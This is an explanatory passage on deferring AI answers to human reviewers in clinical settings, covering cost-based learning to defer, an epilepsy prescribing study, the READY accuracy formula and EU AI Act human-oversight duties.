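Suppose an error costs $100, a six-minute review costs $6, and using the AI's existing answer adds no cost. The table's probabilities of a correct answer are invented.

| Question | AI | Infection-control nurse | Pharmacist | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How long to isolate a child | 60% right, $40 | 95% right, $11 | 70% right, $36 | Nurse |
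| Whether two drugs interact | 80% right, $20 | 60% right, $46 | 96% right, $10 | Pharmacist |
| How to lay out a discharge letter | 85% right, $15 | 85% right, $21 | 80% right, $26 | AI |

A threshold of 90% would send all three questions to a person. Learning to defer keeps the third with the AI, because neither reviewer is more likely than the AI to be right.

Montreuil and colleagues extend the method so that the system also chooses what information to give the expert. The same passage may correct one person's mistake and not help another, so the best reviewer can depend on what information is sent. If fetching the isolation protocol cost $1 and raised the pharmacist's chance of being right from 70% to 97%, the pharmacist would cost $10 and be a better choice than the nurse at $11.

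Training data is hard to get because the method needs graded questions that every expert has answered without extra information. Two reviewers answering 300 questions at six minutes each would need 60 hours in total. A hospital could start with a simple table of which reviewers handle which topics and update it as it grades their decisions.

### Deferral in epilepsy care

In *Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care*, Rajesh, Sharma and colleagues (2026) studied a setting where reviewers are especially scarce. They had a language model use notes from doctors in Uganda to predict which seizure medicines those doctors had prescribed to children. Neurologists who read the model's reasoning traced its errors to Western prescribing habits that didn't fit local practice.

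The researchers had the model write lessons from its errors on 50 patients, which produced a series of prompts. They kept the five that did best on separate validation patients. With each prompt, the model ranks three possible combinations of medicines, which score 0.85, 0.11 and 0.04 from first to third. The confidence in a combination is the weighted average of its scores across the five prompts. If the prompts have equal weight, and a combination ranks first with four of them and second with the other, its confidence is 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.11, or 0.70.

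The averaged system's first choice matched the doctor's prescription 70% and 75% of the time in two groups of patients. Its precision was 95% on the half of cases where it was most confident and 99% on the top quarter. The remaining cases would go to a specialist.

"Correct" here means the medicines matched the treating doctor's choice. The study didn't check doses or whether the patients got better. The system also defers based only on its own confidence, without estimating whether the specialist would do better, so it is closer to the hospital's gate than to full learning to defer. No specialist reviewed the deferred cases in the test, so the results cover only the cases the AI would keep.

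### Measuring the AI and its reviewers as one system

READY, the framework in which Chatrath and colleagues compared 16 AI systems, puts both parts into one figure:

**overall accuracy = c × a + (1 − c) × h**

Here c is coverage, a is the accuracy of released answers, and h is the share of reviewed cases that end up right. At the hospital, c is 0.81 and a is 0.944. If reviewers correct 70% of the 105 errors they see and leave the 85 right answers unchanged, h is 83%. Overall accuracy is then 92.4%, up from 85% without a gate.

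The formula also gives the reviewer accuracy needed to meet a target. To reach 95% overall with the same gate, h would have to be 97.4%, which allows at most five mistakes in 190 cases. Even perfect reviewers would bring the total to only 95.5%, because 45 wrong answers never reach them, so a hospital that wants a higher total has to improve the gate.

Chatrath and colleagues chose each system's threshold on 375 cases, fixed it, and tested it on another 375. A system qualified only if the lower bound of its estimated accuracy met the 76% target. GLM-5.2 needed the fewest reviews, at 10.9% of cases, but failed because its estimated accuracy was 76.2% with a lower bound of 72.5%. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five different confidence values, so no threshold separated its cases well enough, and it qualified only by sending every case to a person.

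No one reviewed the cases in this study. The researchers, who work at Scale AI, assumed that reviewers would get 90% of their cases right, which also caps the accuracy of the whole system at 90%. They also calculated how low that rate could go before a system stopped qualifying. The minimum was 67.7% for Sonnet 5 and 80.5% for GPT-5.4. These minimums matter more to a hospital than the ranking, because the hospital can compare them with its own reviewers' results. Its reviewers may also do worse as the gate improves, since the cases left for them will tend to be harder.

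### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The oversight has to match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. The people responsible must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for problems;
- stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, which the Act calls automation bias;
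- interpret its output correctly;
- ignore, override or reverse that output, or decide not to use the system at all;
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure.

Under Article 26, organisations that use such a system must give the job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to check every output, so a gate that releases most answers without review could be allowed in principle. The article also sets no minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. A hospital could satisfy the wording about automation bias with a training course, but the doctors in the Pakistani trial had completed one and still followed bad advice. Measuring the share of errors that reviewers catch would give much better evidence that oversight works.

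These duties don't apply yet. The EU's Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect on July 27, 2026, postponed them (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). They begin on December 2, 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as emergency patient triage, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. An assistant that only looks up internal protocols may fall outside both groups. If it calculated doses for individual patients, it could count as a medical device, and the hospital would need legal advice on which duties apply.
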